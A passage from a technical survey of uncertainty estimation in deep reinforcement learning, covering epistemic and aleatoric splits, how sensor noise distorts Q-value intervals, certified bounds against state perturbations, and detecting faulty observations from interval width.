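Deep kernel learning does not meet requirements 2 and 4 because it has no aleatoric estimate to compare with, although its agent earned high rewards with epistemic sampling. For the other three methods, epistemic sampling did much better than aleatoric sampling, as Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer's calculation for Thompson sampling would suggest.

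The failures on requirement 1 are harder to interpret. Charpentier and colleagues rescaled each method's uncertainty to run from 0 to 1, so their curves show whether it rises or falls but not its size. The action values also grow as the agent improves. With one point per step and $\gamma = 0.99$, a CartPole episode of 20 steps has a discounted return of 18, and one of 200 steps has a return of 87. If an ensemble's members always disagreed by 10%, their disagreement would rise from 1.8 to 8.7 even though their relative accuracy stayed the same.

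On requirement 3, deep kernel learning and PostNet gave the noise states much higher uncertainty than normal states, while dropout and ensembles separated the two poorly. The ensemble's networks were trained independently and lacked the fixed prior networks that EQN uses, so a better-designed ensemble might separate them better. The noise states were also easy to detect, because the noise had a standard deviation of 1 and a CartPole episode ends when the pole tilts more than 0.26 radians (15 degrees). About 79% of the noise states exceeded that tilt.

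The milder disturbances are closer to real faults. Deep kernel learning and PostNet consistently became less certain when the observed states were disturbed. Under moderate disturbance in LunarLander, the PostNet agent still avoided crashing but was less certain away from the landing zone. Under strong disturbance, its uncertainty rose markedly as it approached the ground, and it crashed. Disturbed actions were the hardest to detect, and no method has a guarantee for them. The existing guarantees concern states scaled towards infinity, so they do not cover corrupted states whose values look ordinary.

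### What moves uncertainty from one side to the other

As with single frames of Pong, the split depends on what the agent observes. In an example from Hoel and colleagues, the agent drives a truck, and an approaching car has slowed down behind another car that turned off. The agent expects the approaching car to turn too. They count this doubt about the driver's intention as aleatoric. Suppose that the car turns with probability 0.9, giving a return of 10, and otherwise hits the truck, giving −10. The variance of the return is 36, and more data would not reduce it. If the agent could see a reliable turn signal, the aleatoric variance given the signal would be zero. The networks would first have to learn what the signal means, so the epistemic variance would initially go up. Sensor noise similarly hides part of the state.

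The policy also affects the variance of the return, even in a deterministic environment. Suppose the next state offers one action with a return of 10 and another with a return of 0. Ignoring the discount, the variance is 25 if the agent always chooses uniformly at random, 4.75 if it does so 10% of the time and otherwise takes the better action, and about 0.5 if it does so 1% of the time. The environment is the same in all three cases, and the agent need not have learned anything between the last two. *Stochastic Actor-Critic* classifies this spread as aleatoric, although the agent can remove it by acting differently.

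Moerland, Broekens and Jonker (2017) used the spread of returns to guide exploration in *Efficient exploration with Double Uncertain Value Networks*. They argue that in deterministic environments an agent should be optimistic about actions with variable returns, because it can learn to obtain the high returns every time. Their network outputs a mean and a standard deviation for the return and uses dropout to represent uncertainty about both. To act, the agent draws a dropout mask, samples a return for each action and takes the action with the highest sample. In a chain of states where only an unbroken series of correct choices earns a reward, agents explored better using both kinds of uncertainty than using either alone. An agent that acted at random 5% of the time learned nothing, even on the shortest chain. On standard control tasks, the differences were small.

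However, the network's standard deviation probably does not measure the spread of returns. Its training target is $\gamma$ times the standard deviation at the next step. If the policy chooses equally often between two next actions, one that always returns 10 and one that always returns 0, the target is zero, although the return has a standard deviation of $5\gamma$. Repeated exact updates with $\gamma < 1$ shrink every standard deviation to zero. The spread that drives exploration therefore comes from the network's initialization and disappears with training, so it behaves like epistemic uncertainty.

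With limited data, the epistemic and aleatoric estimates can also both miss some of the uncertainty. Take the coin that returns +1 or −1, with true variance 1. If two quantile networks fit the same $n$ tosses perfectly, their disagreement is zero and their aleatoric estimate is on average $1 - 1/n$, which is 0 after one toss and 0.9 after ten. The missing $1/n$ is the variance of the sample mean, so it is epistemic uncertainty that neither estimate includes. Epistemic uncertainty can instead be counted as aleatoric. *ADDQ* points out that the spread learned by a distributional agent contains an epistemic component that shrinks with more samples.

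### Whether the separation can be trusted

*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) argues that machine learning has given the two terms several incompatible meanings. It disputes, for example, the common claim that only epistemic uncertainty rises for inputs far from the training data. The spread of learned quantiles can rise there too, depending on how the network extrapolates. *Epistemic Artificial Intelligence is Essential for Machine Learning Models* (2025) describes uncertainty methods in reinforcement learning as successful in practice but lacking theoretical soundness and convergence guarantees.

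Splitting the uncertainty can be defended as useful even if the split is not unique. If a designer fixes the observations, the policy and the prior, the law of total variance defines both parts exactly. The grid worlds show that an estimate can then respond to the right source of uncertainty, and using two thresholds helped in the truck example. This defence is stronger for a trained agent with a frozen policy than for one that is still learning.

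The estimates are hard to test directly because the true values are usually unknown. *Cooperative Variance Estimation and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) proposes a way to separate the two parts in supervised learning, but it could check its aleatoric estimates against the truth on only two of its groups of datasets. Wizgall, Tirpitz and Seiler (2026) address this problem in *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk* by using 13 partly synthetic datasets with known posteriors. Their framework compares each estimate with the correct value under several definitions and measures how strongly the two estimates are entangled.

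Indirect tests of epistemic uncertainty can be misleading. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) compared fourteen methods on data that many people had labelled, where the variation between labels approximates the true aleatoric uncertainty. It scored each method's epistemic estimates on how well they identified the model's avoidable error, and also on common substitute tests such as detecting out-of-distribution inputs. Some methods that did well on one test did poorly on another. PostNet's success at recognising noise states is therefore limited evidence that its epistemic variance measures the error in a Q-value.

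## What noise in the observations does to the interval

Every method described so far computes its interval from the network's input, and noise from a faulty sensor changes that input without changing the true state. The learned interval can account for noise that was present in training, but if the noise appears only once the network is in use, the network outputs the interval for a different state.

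A simple case shows both effects. The state is a number $s$, uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 in training, and we consider one action with value $10s$. Its returns are normally distributed, and their correct 90% interval has a half-width of 0.5 in every state.

### Noise that is present during training

Suppose that the sensor is right 90% of the time and otherwise outputs a random number between 0 and 1. When it reads 0.8, the true state is 0.8 in nine cases out of ten and could be anything in the tenth. For a reading $o$, the law of total variance gives

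$$\mathrm{Var}(G \mid o) = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(G \mid s) \mid o\big] + \mathrm{Var}\big(Q(s) \mid o\big)$$

The last term is the spread in value among the true states that could have produced the reading, and it is zero for a perfect sensor. A network trained to predict quantiles from complete returns would learn a 90% interval of about [5.0, 8.5] for the reading 0.8, instead of [7.5, 8.5].

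More data of the same kind would not narrow this interval, and several networks trained on such data would agree on it. The noise therefore looks aleatoric in the variance split, although a better sensor would remove it. The interval is also the same for every reading of 0.8, so it accounts for possible faults without identifying which readings are faulty.

Rare faults hardly affect the interval. If the sensor fails 2% of the time, the interval for a reading of 0.8 is [7.45, 8.51], because a 90% interval can leave out 5% of returns on each side and misleading readings are too rare to exceed that. Faults that are visible in the observation are easier to handle. If the failing sensor outputs a blank instead of a random number, the network can learn an interval of about [0.5, 9.5] for blanks and keep the narrow intervals for all other readings.

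These figures assume the labels are complete returns. A DQN or QR-DQN builds its labels from the next observation, which may also be faulty, and the result can be much worse. Suppose the true state stays fixed throughout a run, each reward averages $s/10$, and $\gamma = 0.99$, so the value is still $10s$. Faults occur independently in each reading, so the probability that both the current reading and the next one are correct is only 81%. To a network that sees one reading at a time, the state therefore seems to jump at random about every five steps. For a reading of 0.8, the Bellman equation then gives a value of 5.14, while the returns that follow such readings average 7.7. The learned 90% interval is roughly [4.0, 6.2] and contains about 2% of those returns.

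Stacking frames, as DQN does, largely solves this problem when the faults are independent. At least two of four readings are correct 99.6% of the time, and two matching readings are enough to identify the state. Stacking doesn't help when a frozen camera repeats the same wrong image.

### Noise that appears only in use

Now suppose the sensor worked perfectly in training and fails afterwards. The true state is 0.2, but the sensor reads 0.8. The network evaluates the action at 0.8 and outputs the interval [7.5, 8.5], whereas the true value is 2. The interval's midpoint is off by 6, which is twelve times the half-width.

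The interval's width does not show when a reading of 0.8 is wrong, because similar readings were common in training. The network's estimate for a state of 0.8 is accurate, and the members of an ensemble would give similar estimates. A reading of 1.6 might produce a wider interval, since no training state had that value and ensemble members may extrapolate differently. But the width would then reflect how unusual the reading is, which can differ from how wrong it is. For example, a reading of 1.02 when the state is 1 is unusual but only slightly wrong.

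Even the value of 2 is accurate only if the sensor recovers, because an action value is the expected return when the agent follows its policy on correct observations from the next step onwards. If the fault persists, the agent keeps choosing actions for the wrong state, and its actual return may be even lower.

### How far a sensor error moves the value

Write the observation as $s + e$, where $e$ is the sensor error. A Taylor expansion gives the resulting error in the value:

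$$Q(s+e,a) - Q(s,a) \approx \nabla_s Q(s,a)\cdot e + \tfrac{1}{2}\,e^{\top} H e$$

Here $\nabla_s Q$ is the gradient of the value with respect to the state, and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives. For small errors the first term dominates, so the value error is about the gradient times the observation error. In the example the gradient is 10 and the sensor error 0.6, which gives exactly 6 because the value is a straight line. If the sensor errors have mean zero and covariance $\Sigma_e$, the first term adds a variance of

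$$\nabla_s Q^{\top}\,\Sigma_e\,\nabla_s Q$$

to the value, and the second shifts its mean by half the trace of $H\Sigma_e$.

Standard prediction intervals do not account for the error that sensor noise causes in the estimated action value. Learned quantiles, ensembles and evidential networks compute the interval's width for the observed input alone, and conformal calibration allows for sensor noise only if the calibration data contain the same noise. None of these methods uses the size of the sensor error or the gradient of the action value with respect to the input.

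The omission matters most where the value changes quickly from state to state. The table compares the reported half-width with the one needed for 90% coverage when the sensor error is normally distributed with standard deviation 0.1. The comparison treats all true states near the reading as equally likely.

| Gradient of the value | Reported half-width | Required half-width |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.53 |
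| 10 | 0.5 | 1.72 |
| 50 | 0.5 | 8.24 |

A network trained on complete returns with this noise would have learned the widths in the last column, except possibly near the ends of the range.

With images, the direction of the error matters as much as its size. The four stacked frames of a DQN contain 28,224 pixel values. If the action value's gradient with respect to each pixel has magnitude 0.01 and each pixel is off by 0.01, random errors mostly cancel and change the value by about 0.017. An adversary who chooses the sign of every error can change it by 2.8, which is 168 times as much.

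A similar calculation shows when an error can change the agent's choice. Yang, Hung and colleagues (2021), in *Training a Resilient Q-Network against Observational Interference*, prove that the best action stays the same for all observation errors smaller than

$$\min_{a \ne a^*} \frac{Q(s,a^*) - Q(s,a)}{L_a}$$

where $a^*$ is the best action and $L_a$ is the steepest slope of the gap between the two values near $s$. Suppose the agent in the example also has a safe action that is always worth 5. At a reading of 0.8 the gap is 3 and its slope is 10, so errors below 0.3 cannot change which action is best. The actual error of 0.6 can, and at the true state of 0.2 the safe action is the better one. The formula protects only the choice of action. If an error raised every action's value by 6, the choice would remain correct while every interval was wrong.

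### Experiments with noisy observations

A limited search found no study that injects noise into a DQN's observations and reports the width of its prediction intervals. Most of the closest experiments report rewards or success rates. Charpentier and colleagues did track uncertainty under disturbed observations, but they rescaled it to run from 0 to 1. *Detecting Environment Changes via Quantile Spread in Quantile Regression Deep-Q Networks* (Stan, 2025), a bachelor's thesis, examines quantile spread as a sign that the environment has changed.

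*Exploring the Training Robustness of Distributional Reinforcement Learning against Noisy State Observations* (2021) comes closest to the setting needed here and compares DQN with QR-DQN. The Gaussian noise had a standard deviation of 0.05 or 0.1 in CartPole, 0.01 or 0.0125 in Mountain Car, 0.01 or 0.05 in Breakout and 0.05 in Q*bert. However, the networks would give poor intervals in some of these tasks. QR-DQN had 200 quantiles in the two Atari games and 20 in CartPole, but only 2 in Mountain Car. Two quantiles can give at best a 50% interval, and the quantile Huber loss used in all the tasks can narrow it further.

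*Analytic Planning under Uncertainty with Moment Closure* (Sharma and Precup, 2026) studies noisy observations and measures coverage, but not for action values and not with discrete actions. The agent learns a model that predicts a normal distribution for the next observation, and an ensemble supplies the epistemic part of the variance. The Bellman target averages the value over this distribution, so it includes the shift in mean value that noise causes when the value function is curved. A simpler version uses only the predicted mean observation and misses that shift.

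Sharma and Precup added Gaussian noise with standard deviations of 0.025 and 0.05 to the observations during training. Over ten random seeds on a cart-and-pole task, the full method earned more reward than the simpler version, and the gap widened as the noise increased. On a pendulum task, the coverage of the model's one-standard-deviation ranges stayed near the nominal 68% throughout training. The ensemble's disagreement stabilized even though the noise continued, as one would expect if the noise had become part of the aleatoric estimate. But the Bellman target is still a single number, so the agent has no interval around its action values.

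Tegho, Budzianowski and Gašić (2017), in *Uncertainty Estimates for Efficient Neural Network-based Dialogue Policy Optimisation*, tested whether uncertainty estimates help when noise increases after training. They trained dialogue agents to help simulated users find a restaurant by choosing among 14 actions. The agents received 15% of the users' intended meanings incorrectly in training and 45% in testing. The benchmark compared a plain DQN with versions that used dropout, bootstrapped heads or Bayes-by-Backprop, which learns a mean and a spread for every network weight. It also included an older method based on Gaussian processes.

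The Gaussian process method had the highest success rate in the noisier test, and Bayes-by-Backprop came close. The dropout and bootstrap versions did much worse, and by the end of training even the plain DQN nearly matched the best methods. These results are averages over only three runs, and they are weak evidence that the uncertainty estimates themselves helped, since in testing the agents took the action with the highest value. Tegho and colleagues attribute Bayes-by-Backprop's more stable learning to the regularising effect of its training loss, which could also explain its robustness.

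### Telling the agent that its perception is unreliable

Unlike a DQN playing Atari, the dialogue agents received a belief state as input, a list of 268 numbers that includes probabilities for what the user might want. The input could therefore directly reflect doubts about what the user had said. A value network with such an input can learn wider intervals for doubtful observations than for clear ones.

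Yang and colleagues train an agent, the causal inference Q-network (CIQ), with a label that indicates whether each observation is faulty. CIQ learns to predict the label and uses it to choose between two value networks. After training, it no longer receives the label and has to rely on its own prediction. If a QR-DQN had the true label in the example with 10% random readings, its interval of [5.0, 8.5] for a reading of 0.8 would split into [7.5, 8.5] for correct readings and about [0.5, 9.5] for faulty ones. But the label is hard to predict, because a single faulty reading of 0.8 looks the same as a correct one.

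The experiments used observation faults that were easier to recognise: observations replaced with zeros, frozen images, adversarial errors, and Gaussian noise as large as the natural variation of the states. The table shows how often CartPole agents given observations with Gaussian noise took the same action as they would have on the clean observation.

| Share of observations with noise | DQN | CIQ |
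|---|---|---|
| 10% | 82.1% | 99.6% |
| 20% | 72.2% | 98.5% |
| 30% | 69.7% | 98.1% |

CIQ also performed well when faults became more frequent after training. An agent trained with 30% faulty observations scored 185.7 when 50% were faulty, close to the target of 195. The learned labels transferred less well to a new type of fault. An agent trained only on Gaussian noise scored 154.2 against adversarial errors, and training on both types raised the score to 195.

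*Does Knowledge About Perceptual Uncertainty Help an Agent in Automated Driving?* (Grabowsky, Mütze and colleagues, 2025) goes further by giving the agent perfect information about its faults during use as well. In a driving simulator, the agent has to cover 150 metres of straight road as fast as possible without hitting the cars ahead. It sees a simplified overhead image from which the experimenters sometimes delete other cars. The informed agent receives a signal that shows which cars are missing. All the agents learn a policy directly with PPO, so they have no Q-value intervals, but the results are relevant to whether such information changes behaviour.

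An agent trained only on correct images behaved much as the wrong-state example suggests. It braked 57% of the time when it saw every car. When the nearest car ahead was missing from the image, it braked only 15% of the time and always crashed. Two other agents trained with a changing mixture of faults, one with the signal and one without it, and the table gives their results on the same mixture.

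| Measure | Without the signal | With the signal |
|---|---|---|
| Trials completed | 58% | 33% |
| Distance travelled | 133 m | 116 m |
| Share of time spent braking | 70% | 57% |
| Distance to the car ahead | 38 m | 29 m |

Grabowsky and colleagues emphasise that the informed agent adapted: it kept its distance when a car ahead was missing and closed up when the signal showed that the image was correct. But it completed fewer trials and earned about 16% less reward on average, so the experiment shows that an agent can respond to information about its perception, but not that it benefits. An ideal agent could ignore the signal and do no worse than an uninformed one, which suggests that the shortfall came from training rather than from the information. With 60 test episodes per agent, the difference in completed trials is unlikely to be due to luck in testing. However, each result comes from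 one selected policy, and another training run might have turned out differently.

### Sampling the states behind a reading

An agent can also add the effect of sensor noise after training. It draws many plausible true states for the current reading, runs the network on each and combines the results. For an interval over returns, it would pool the learned quantiles from all the draws and take the 5th and 95th percentiles of the pool. With a reading of 0.5 and normal sensor errors of standard deviation 0.1, this gives about [3.3, 6.7] in the example, the same width as the interval learned by training with the noise.

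The agent has to draw states from the distribution of the true state given the reading, which depends on both the sensor and how common each state is. Adding random errors to the reading works as a shortcut when the errors are symmetric and nearby states are about equally common. It fails for the sensor that occasionally outputs a random number. If the sensor reads 0.8 when the true state is 0.2, and the agent draws states around 0.8 with a standard deviation of 0.1, the true state is six standard deviations away and will practically never be drawn.

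Random changes to an image's pixels produce pictures unlike any in training, and the network's outputs for them may mean little. Varying something meaningful in the image works better. In *Certifiable Robustness to Adversarial State Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Everett, Lütjens and How, 2020), an adversary moves the ball in Pong down by up to seven pixels. The agent tries every upward shift from zero to a chosen maximum, runs the DQN on each resulting image and takes the action whose lowest value is highest. Over 50 games per setting, this recovered much of the lost score until the chosen maximum reached the actual shift. Beyond that, the agent became too cautious. The method required knowing in advance which object had moved and in which direction.

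Trying every possibility works in Pong because the ball can only move by whole pixels. In a continuous state, the lowest sampled value is never below the true minimum and is usually above it, so a sampled worst case is usually too optimistic.

### Guaranteed bounds on the Q-value

The agent can pass the whole range of possible states through the network at once to get a bound that holds for all of them. Lütjens, Everett and How (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, first applied this technique to a DQN, adapting a method for image classifiers. They assume that each component of the observation is off by at most a known amount $\epsilon_i$, so the true state lies in a box around the observation.

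The calculation goes through the network layer by layer. Most units in a DQN are rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass positive inputs on unchanged and output zero for negative ones. For each unit, the method works out the range of inputs that the box allows. If the range is entirely positive or entirely negative, the unit behaves like a straight line and the calculation remains exact. If the range runs from a negative number $l$ to a positive number $u$, the method encloses the unit's output between two parallel lines:

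$$\frac{u}{u-l}\,z \;\le\; \max(0,z) \;\le\; \frac{u}{u-l}\,(z-l)$$

where $z$ is the unit's input. Replacing each unit by whichever line gives the lower final value turns the network into a linear function of the state, with slopes $A_i$ and a constant $\Gamma$. Its minimum over the box is

$$Q_l(o,a) = \sum_i A_i\,o_i + \Gamma - \sum_i \epsilon_i\,|A_i|$$

The last sum is the worst-case form of the gradient rule. If every unit is linear over the whole box, the $A_i$ are the components of the gradient and the bound is exact. The upper bound follows in the same way.

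A network with a single ReLU shows how the bound becomes loose. Let $Q(s) = 10\max(0, s - 0.5)$ and let the sensor read 0.6. If the error is at most 0.05, the ReLU's input lies between 0.05 and 0.15, and the method finds the exact range of values, from 0.5 to 1.5. If the error is at most 0.3, the input lies between −0.2 and 0.4. The line bounding the ReLU from below then has a slope of 2/3, so the guaranteed lower bound is $10 \times \tfrac{2}{3} \times (-0.2) = -1.33$, although the network's output is never negative. In a large network, this looseness accumulates from layer to layer. In one example from Everett and colleagues, the lower bound was 0.16, while the lowest value among exhaustively sampled states was 0.3.

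The agent takes the action with the highest lower bound. In the first example, with a reading of 0.8, a maximum error of 0.6 and a safe action worth 5, the state lies between 0.2 and 1. The risky action is worth between 2 and 10, so the agent picks the safe one. If the assumed maximum error were only 0.1, the risky action's lower bound would be 7, and the agent would wrongly choose it. Everett and colleagues also describe a rule that subtracts a multiple of the gap between the upper and lower bounds, so the width caused by sensor error directly affects the decision.

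Their experiments measured how the worst-case choice affects an agent's performance. In CartPole, adversarial errors of 0.075 cut the average reward from 200 to 105, and assuming a maximum error of 0.1 brought it back to 200. In a task where a robot has to avoid a pedestrian, assuming a moderate maximum error reduced collisions and raised the reward, but rewards fell sharply once the assumed error exceeded about 0.2. At 2.0, the robot ran away from the pedestrian and never reached its goal. Loose bounds were not the main cause of these results, since a slower method with tighter bounds chose the same action more than 99% of the time for errors below 0.1. The computation takes little time for small networks, at 0.68 milliseconds per decision in CartPole compared with 0.24 for the DQN alone.

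### What the guarantee assumes

The guarantee covers the network's output, not the return. It applies to the true action value only if the network has learned that value exactly, from clean observations. Everett and colleagues acknowledge that this is unrealistic and suggest moving both bounds outward by the network's largest error $\alpha$, if it is known. The interval methods described earlier could estimate $\alpha$, but without a guarantee.

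Returns also vary around their mean. To account for this, the interval could run from the lower bound on a QR-DQN's 5% quantile to the upper bound on its 95% quantile. For the reading of 0.8 with a maximum error of 0.6, this gives [1.5, 10.5]. If the quantiles are accurate and the sensor works again from the next step, the interval contains at least 90% of the returns from the true state, whichever it is. If the noise continues, the agent may later choose worse actions than those the learned values are based on, and its average return can fall below even the guaranteed lower value.

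Many sensors have no maximum error. For normally distributed noise, Everett and colleagues propose a bound of two standard deviations, which covers 95% of errors in a single component of the observation. If the errors in CartPole's four components are independent, all four stay within two standard deviations only 83% of the time. Keeping all four within the bound 95% of the time requires about 2.5 standard deviations.

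Newer work uses earlier observations to narrow the range of possible states. *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) follows a box of possible states through time in CartPole. At each step, the method predicts where the previous box could have moved and keeps only the part that agrees with the new reading. For example, if the state was between 0.15 and 0.25 and can change by at most 0.05 per step, it must now be between 0.1 and 0.3. A reading of 0.8 with a maximum error of 0.6 excludes everything below 0.2, which leaves states between 0.2 and 0.3 and values between 2 and 3. If the assumed maximum error were 0.1, no state would fit both the prediction and the reading, so the faulty sensor would be detected. The method requires reliable bounds on how the state can change.

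The box in that method is guaranteed to contain the true state, but the method searches 16 points in the box for the lowest action value and could miss a lower one between them. The paper compares two ways of training the last layer of a Double DQN with these boxes. One uses the worst case over the next box in the Bellman target, so caution accumulates from step to step, much as it does when a network passes lower bounds back separately. The other acts cautiously while collecting data but learns from the true next state, which is available in simulation.

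*CAMP in the Odyssey* (2025) trains DQNs to have a larger gap between the values of their actions, so it takes a larger error to change which action has the highest value. This makes the choice of action more robust, but it doesn't make the interval more likely to contain the true value. The paper's CartPole tests add noise with scales from 0.2 to 1.0 to the observed state.

Sampling and guaranteed bounds both need a noise model, and neither can be more reliable than that model. A sensor's datasheet may give the standard deviation of its ordinary errors, but not how large the errors will be when the sensor breaks. In the example, a box large enough to allow for any fault contains every state from 0 to 1, so the interval is [−0.5, 10.5] for every sensor reading.

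## How well interval width detects unreliable observations

An agent that has no model of its sensor's errors can compare each interval with those it produced on clean observations and treat an unusually wide interval as a warning. This can't catch every fault, since the faulty reading of 0.8 in the earlier example gets the same interval as a correct reading of 0.8. How useful the warning is depends on which faults occur and how often the interval is wide for other reasons.

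### From a width to an alarm

The designer chooses a threshold width, and the agent raises an alarm whenever the interval is wider. The detection rate is the share of corrupted observations that trigger the alarm, and the rest are misses. The false alarm rate is the share of clean observations that trigger it. A higher threshold reduces false alarms but causes more misses.

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the detection rate against the false alarm rate at every threshold. The area under it, or AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen corrupted observation has a wider interval than a randomly chosen clean one. It is 1 for perfect separation and 0.5 for guessing. An AUROC below 0.5 means that clean observations tend to have the wider intervals.

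These measures do not depend on how rare corruption is. Suppose that 1% of observations are corrupted, and that the alarm has a detection rate of 90% and a false alarm rate of 5%. Of 10,000 observations, 100 are corrupted. The alarm goes off for 90 of these and for 495 of the 9,900 clean ones, so only 90 of the 585 alarms, or about 15%, are correct.

The table shows how this share changes with the threshold, assuming that interval widths for clean and corrupted observations are normally distributed with the same standard deviation and means 2.93 standard deviations apart.

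| Threshold, in standard deviations above the clean mean | False alarm rate | Detection rate | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 16% | 97% | 6% |
| 1.64 | 5% | 90% | 15% |
| 2.33 | 1% | 73% | 42% |
| 3.09 | 0.1% | 44% | 81% |

The AUROC is 0.98 whichever threshold the designer picks, so even an excellent AUROC is compatible with an alarm that is usually wrong.

A fault that lasts more than one step gives the agent more evidence. If the errors at successive steps were independent, waiting for two alarms in a row would raise the share of correct alarms from 15% to 77%. But successive states resemble each other, so false alarms tend to come in runs. Waiting also lengthens the delay, measured in steps, between the start of the fault and the alarm.

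### Ensembles and dropout in unfamiliar layouts

*Uncertainty-Based Out-of-Distribution Classification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Sedlmeier, Gabor and colleagues, 2020) presents UBOOD, an alarm of this kind for value networks. It relies on an older finding from regression that epistemic uncertainty is roughly inversely proportional to the density of training data around an input. The alarm goes off when uncertainty exceeds its mean on the training data by more than one standard deviation. If the uncertainties were normally distributed, this threshold would correspond to the top row of the table, with 16% false alarms.

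The experiments compared bootstrapped networks with ten heads, the same networks with fixed random priors, and concrete dropout, a version of Monte Carlo dropout that learns its own dropout rates. In one task, the agent had to walk from a random start on the left of a 12 by 4 grid to a random goal on the right. Seven altered versions moved the start and goal zones step by step until they swapped sides. The other task was LunarLander with a movable landing pad, which was in the upper left during training and moved towards the lower right in five altered versions. Training lasted 10,000 episodes, and the test samples came from 30 further episodes in each version.

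Sedlmeier and colleagues report F1 scores, the harmonic mean of the detection rate and the share of alarms that are correct. Bootstrapped heads with priors reached 0.903 in the most altered version of LunarLander. Both bootstrapped methods generally scored higher the more the layout differed from the one in training, and adding priors raised the scores. With concrete dropout, the scores varied widely and had no clear relation to the size of the change. As training went on, the gap between uncertainty in the familiar grid and in the most altered one widened for the bootstrapped heads but not for the dropout network. Sedlmeier and colleagues suggest that dropout's sub-networks may be too similar to each other and have too little capacity.

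An F1 score of 0.9 also depends on how common the unfamiliar samples are. If half of all samples are unfamiliar, a detector that flags every sample scores 0.67, and one that flags 90% of unfamiliar samples and 10% of familiar ones scores 0.90. If only 1% are unfamiliar, 8% of the samples the second detector flags are actually unfamiliar, and its F1 score is 0.15.

The observations in these tests were unfamiliar but accurate. The LunarLander agent's input included the coordinates of the pad, even when they changed. The results are good evidence that an ensemble can detect a new situation when the change appears in its input. It would detect a corrupted reading in the same way only if the reading were also unfamiliar.

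### Quantile spread when the pole changes length

Changed dynamics are a harder test, because the agent's input may not include them. Stan trained a QR-DQN with ten quantiles to balance a pole of length 0.5 in CartPole, then changed the length without retraining. Stan measured spread as the distance between the 25% and 75% quantiles of the chosen action's value, averaged over the second half of each episode and over 100 episodes. A change counted as detected if the spread rose more than 0.01 above the original spread.

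| Pole length | Mean spread | Change detected |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.599 | yes |
| 0.45 | 0.186 | no |
| 0.5 (training) | 0.185 | – |
| 0.55 | 0.185 | no |
| 1 | 2.18 | yes |
| 2 | 2.64 | yes |
| 3 | 2.19 | yes |
| 10 | 1.45 | yes |
| 20 | 1.03 | yes |

The thesis concludes that the spread grows with the change in the environment, but the spread it reports peaks at length 2 and then falls. At length 20, it is less than half its value at length 1. The spread can therefore show that the environment has changed, but not by how much.

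This is probably because the network never receives the pole's length. Its input is the cart's position and speed and the pole's angle and angular speed, so the spread changes only when the new pole brings the agent into different states. With poles of length 0.45 and 0.55, the agent kept the pole balanced and probably stayed in familiar states. With the longest poles, episodes ended early, and the states just before a fall do not necessarily have the widest learned distributions.

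The test used one agent from one random seed. The threshold of 0.01 is about 5% of the original spread, and the thesis does not report how often an unchanged environment would exceed it. Because the test averages over 100 episodes, it shows whether the environment has changed rather than whether a single observation is unreliable.

*Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation* (2025), a paper on robot training, argues that any change in dynamics changes the correct action values and that variance will therefore reveal it. The proof wrongly treats an upper bound on the change's effect as a lower bound. For example, a wind that pushes the agent between two equally valuable states changes the dynamics without changing any action value. Even when the correct values do change, the variance may not, because the trained network is fixed and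 its variance depends only on its inputs.

### Detectors that compare predictions with what happens

Other detectors ignore action values. The simplest measure how unusual an observation is compared with the training data, for example by its distance from their mean. Others learn how observations follow one another. Danesh and Fern published benchmarks for altered dynamics in 2021, with recurrent networks that predict the next observation as baselines. In 2023, Haider and colleagues introduced PEDM, an ensemble of networks that each output a probability distribution for the next state. The detector draws samples $\hat{s}'$ from these distributions and scores the transition by the error of the closest one:

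$$\min_{\hat{s}'} \lVert s' - \hat{s}' \rVert^2$$

Using the closest sample keeps the score low when a random environment produces one of the expected outcomes. DEXTER, by Nasvytis and colleagues (2024), instead extracts statistical features from a moving window of observations and looks for unusual combinations.

Suppose the true state in the wrong-state example can change by at most 0.05 per step, and the sensor jumps from a correct 0.2 to a faulty 0.8. The interval at 0.8 has its normal width because the width depends only on the current reading. A transition detector also uses the previous reading. An accurate prediction from 0.2 is at most 0.25, which is at least 0.55 below the faulty reading, so the detector can catch the fault.

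*Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation* (Prashant, Easwaran and colleagues, 2025) directly compares UBOOD with a new method that trains five autoencoders to reconstruct each next state given the current one and raises an alarm when all five have large errors. The comparison used actor-critic agents, which have a policy network separate from the value network. The table gives both methods' AUROC for rarely visited states and for changed physical constants such as gravity or mass.

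| Task | UBOOD, rare states | UBOOD, changed physics | Transition method, rare states | Transition method, changed physics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LunarLander | 0.850 | 0.583 | 0.852 | 0.714 |
| Ant (walking robot) | 0.877 | 0.376 | 0.936 | 0.860 |
| Pendulum | 0.823 | 0.614 | 0.797 | 0.696 |
| CartPole | 0.755 | 0.669 | 0.771 | 0.737 |

Value uncertainty was nearly as good as the transition method at recognising rare states, and better in Pendulum. It did much worse when the physics changed, and in Ant the uncertainty tended to be lower in the altered environment than in the original. However, the comparison used UBOOD with dropout, the version that Sedlmeier and colleagues had found unreliable, so an ensemble might have done better.

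Prashant and colleagues set their threshold using errors on clean transitions. These errors determine only the false alarm rate, so the threshold does not by itself guarantee a chosen detection rate, although they also state that it does. The guarantee holds only if faulty transitions have errors at least as large as clean ones. For a single autoencoder, a threshold low enough to guarantee 95% detection on this basis would also flag 95% of clean transitions. Requiring all five autoencoders to agree reduces false alarms but also weakens the guarantee.

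### Scores that drift during clean episodes

Many experiments start a fault partway through an episode and compare the scores before and after. This is misleading if the scores change during the episode anyway. Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026), in *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, found that eight of fifteen detectors, including PEDM, appeared to detect an imaginary fault starting a third of the way through clean episodes.

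The correct width of an interval for the return drifts too. If each reward carries independent noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ and $k$ steps remain, the return has standard deviation

$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{1-\gamma^{2k}}{1-\gamma^2}}$$

At $\gamma = 0.99$ this is $7.1\sigma$ with 500 steps left and $3.0\sigma$ with ten left. If a fault doubled the width near the end, the interval would still be narrower than a fault-free one at the start of the episode. An agent that used a single threshold for the whole episode would miss the fault.

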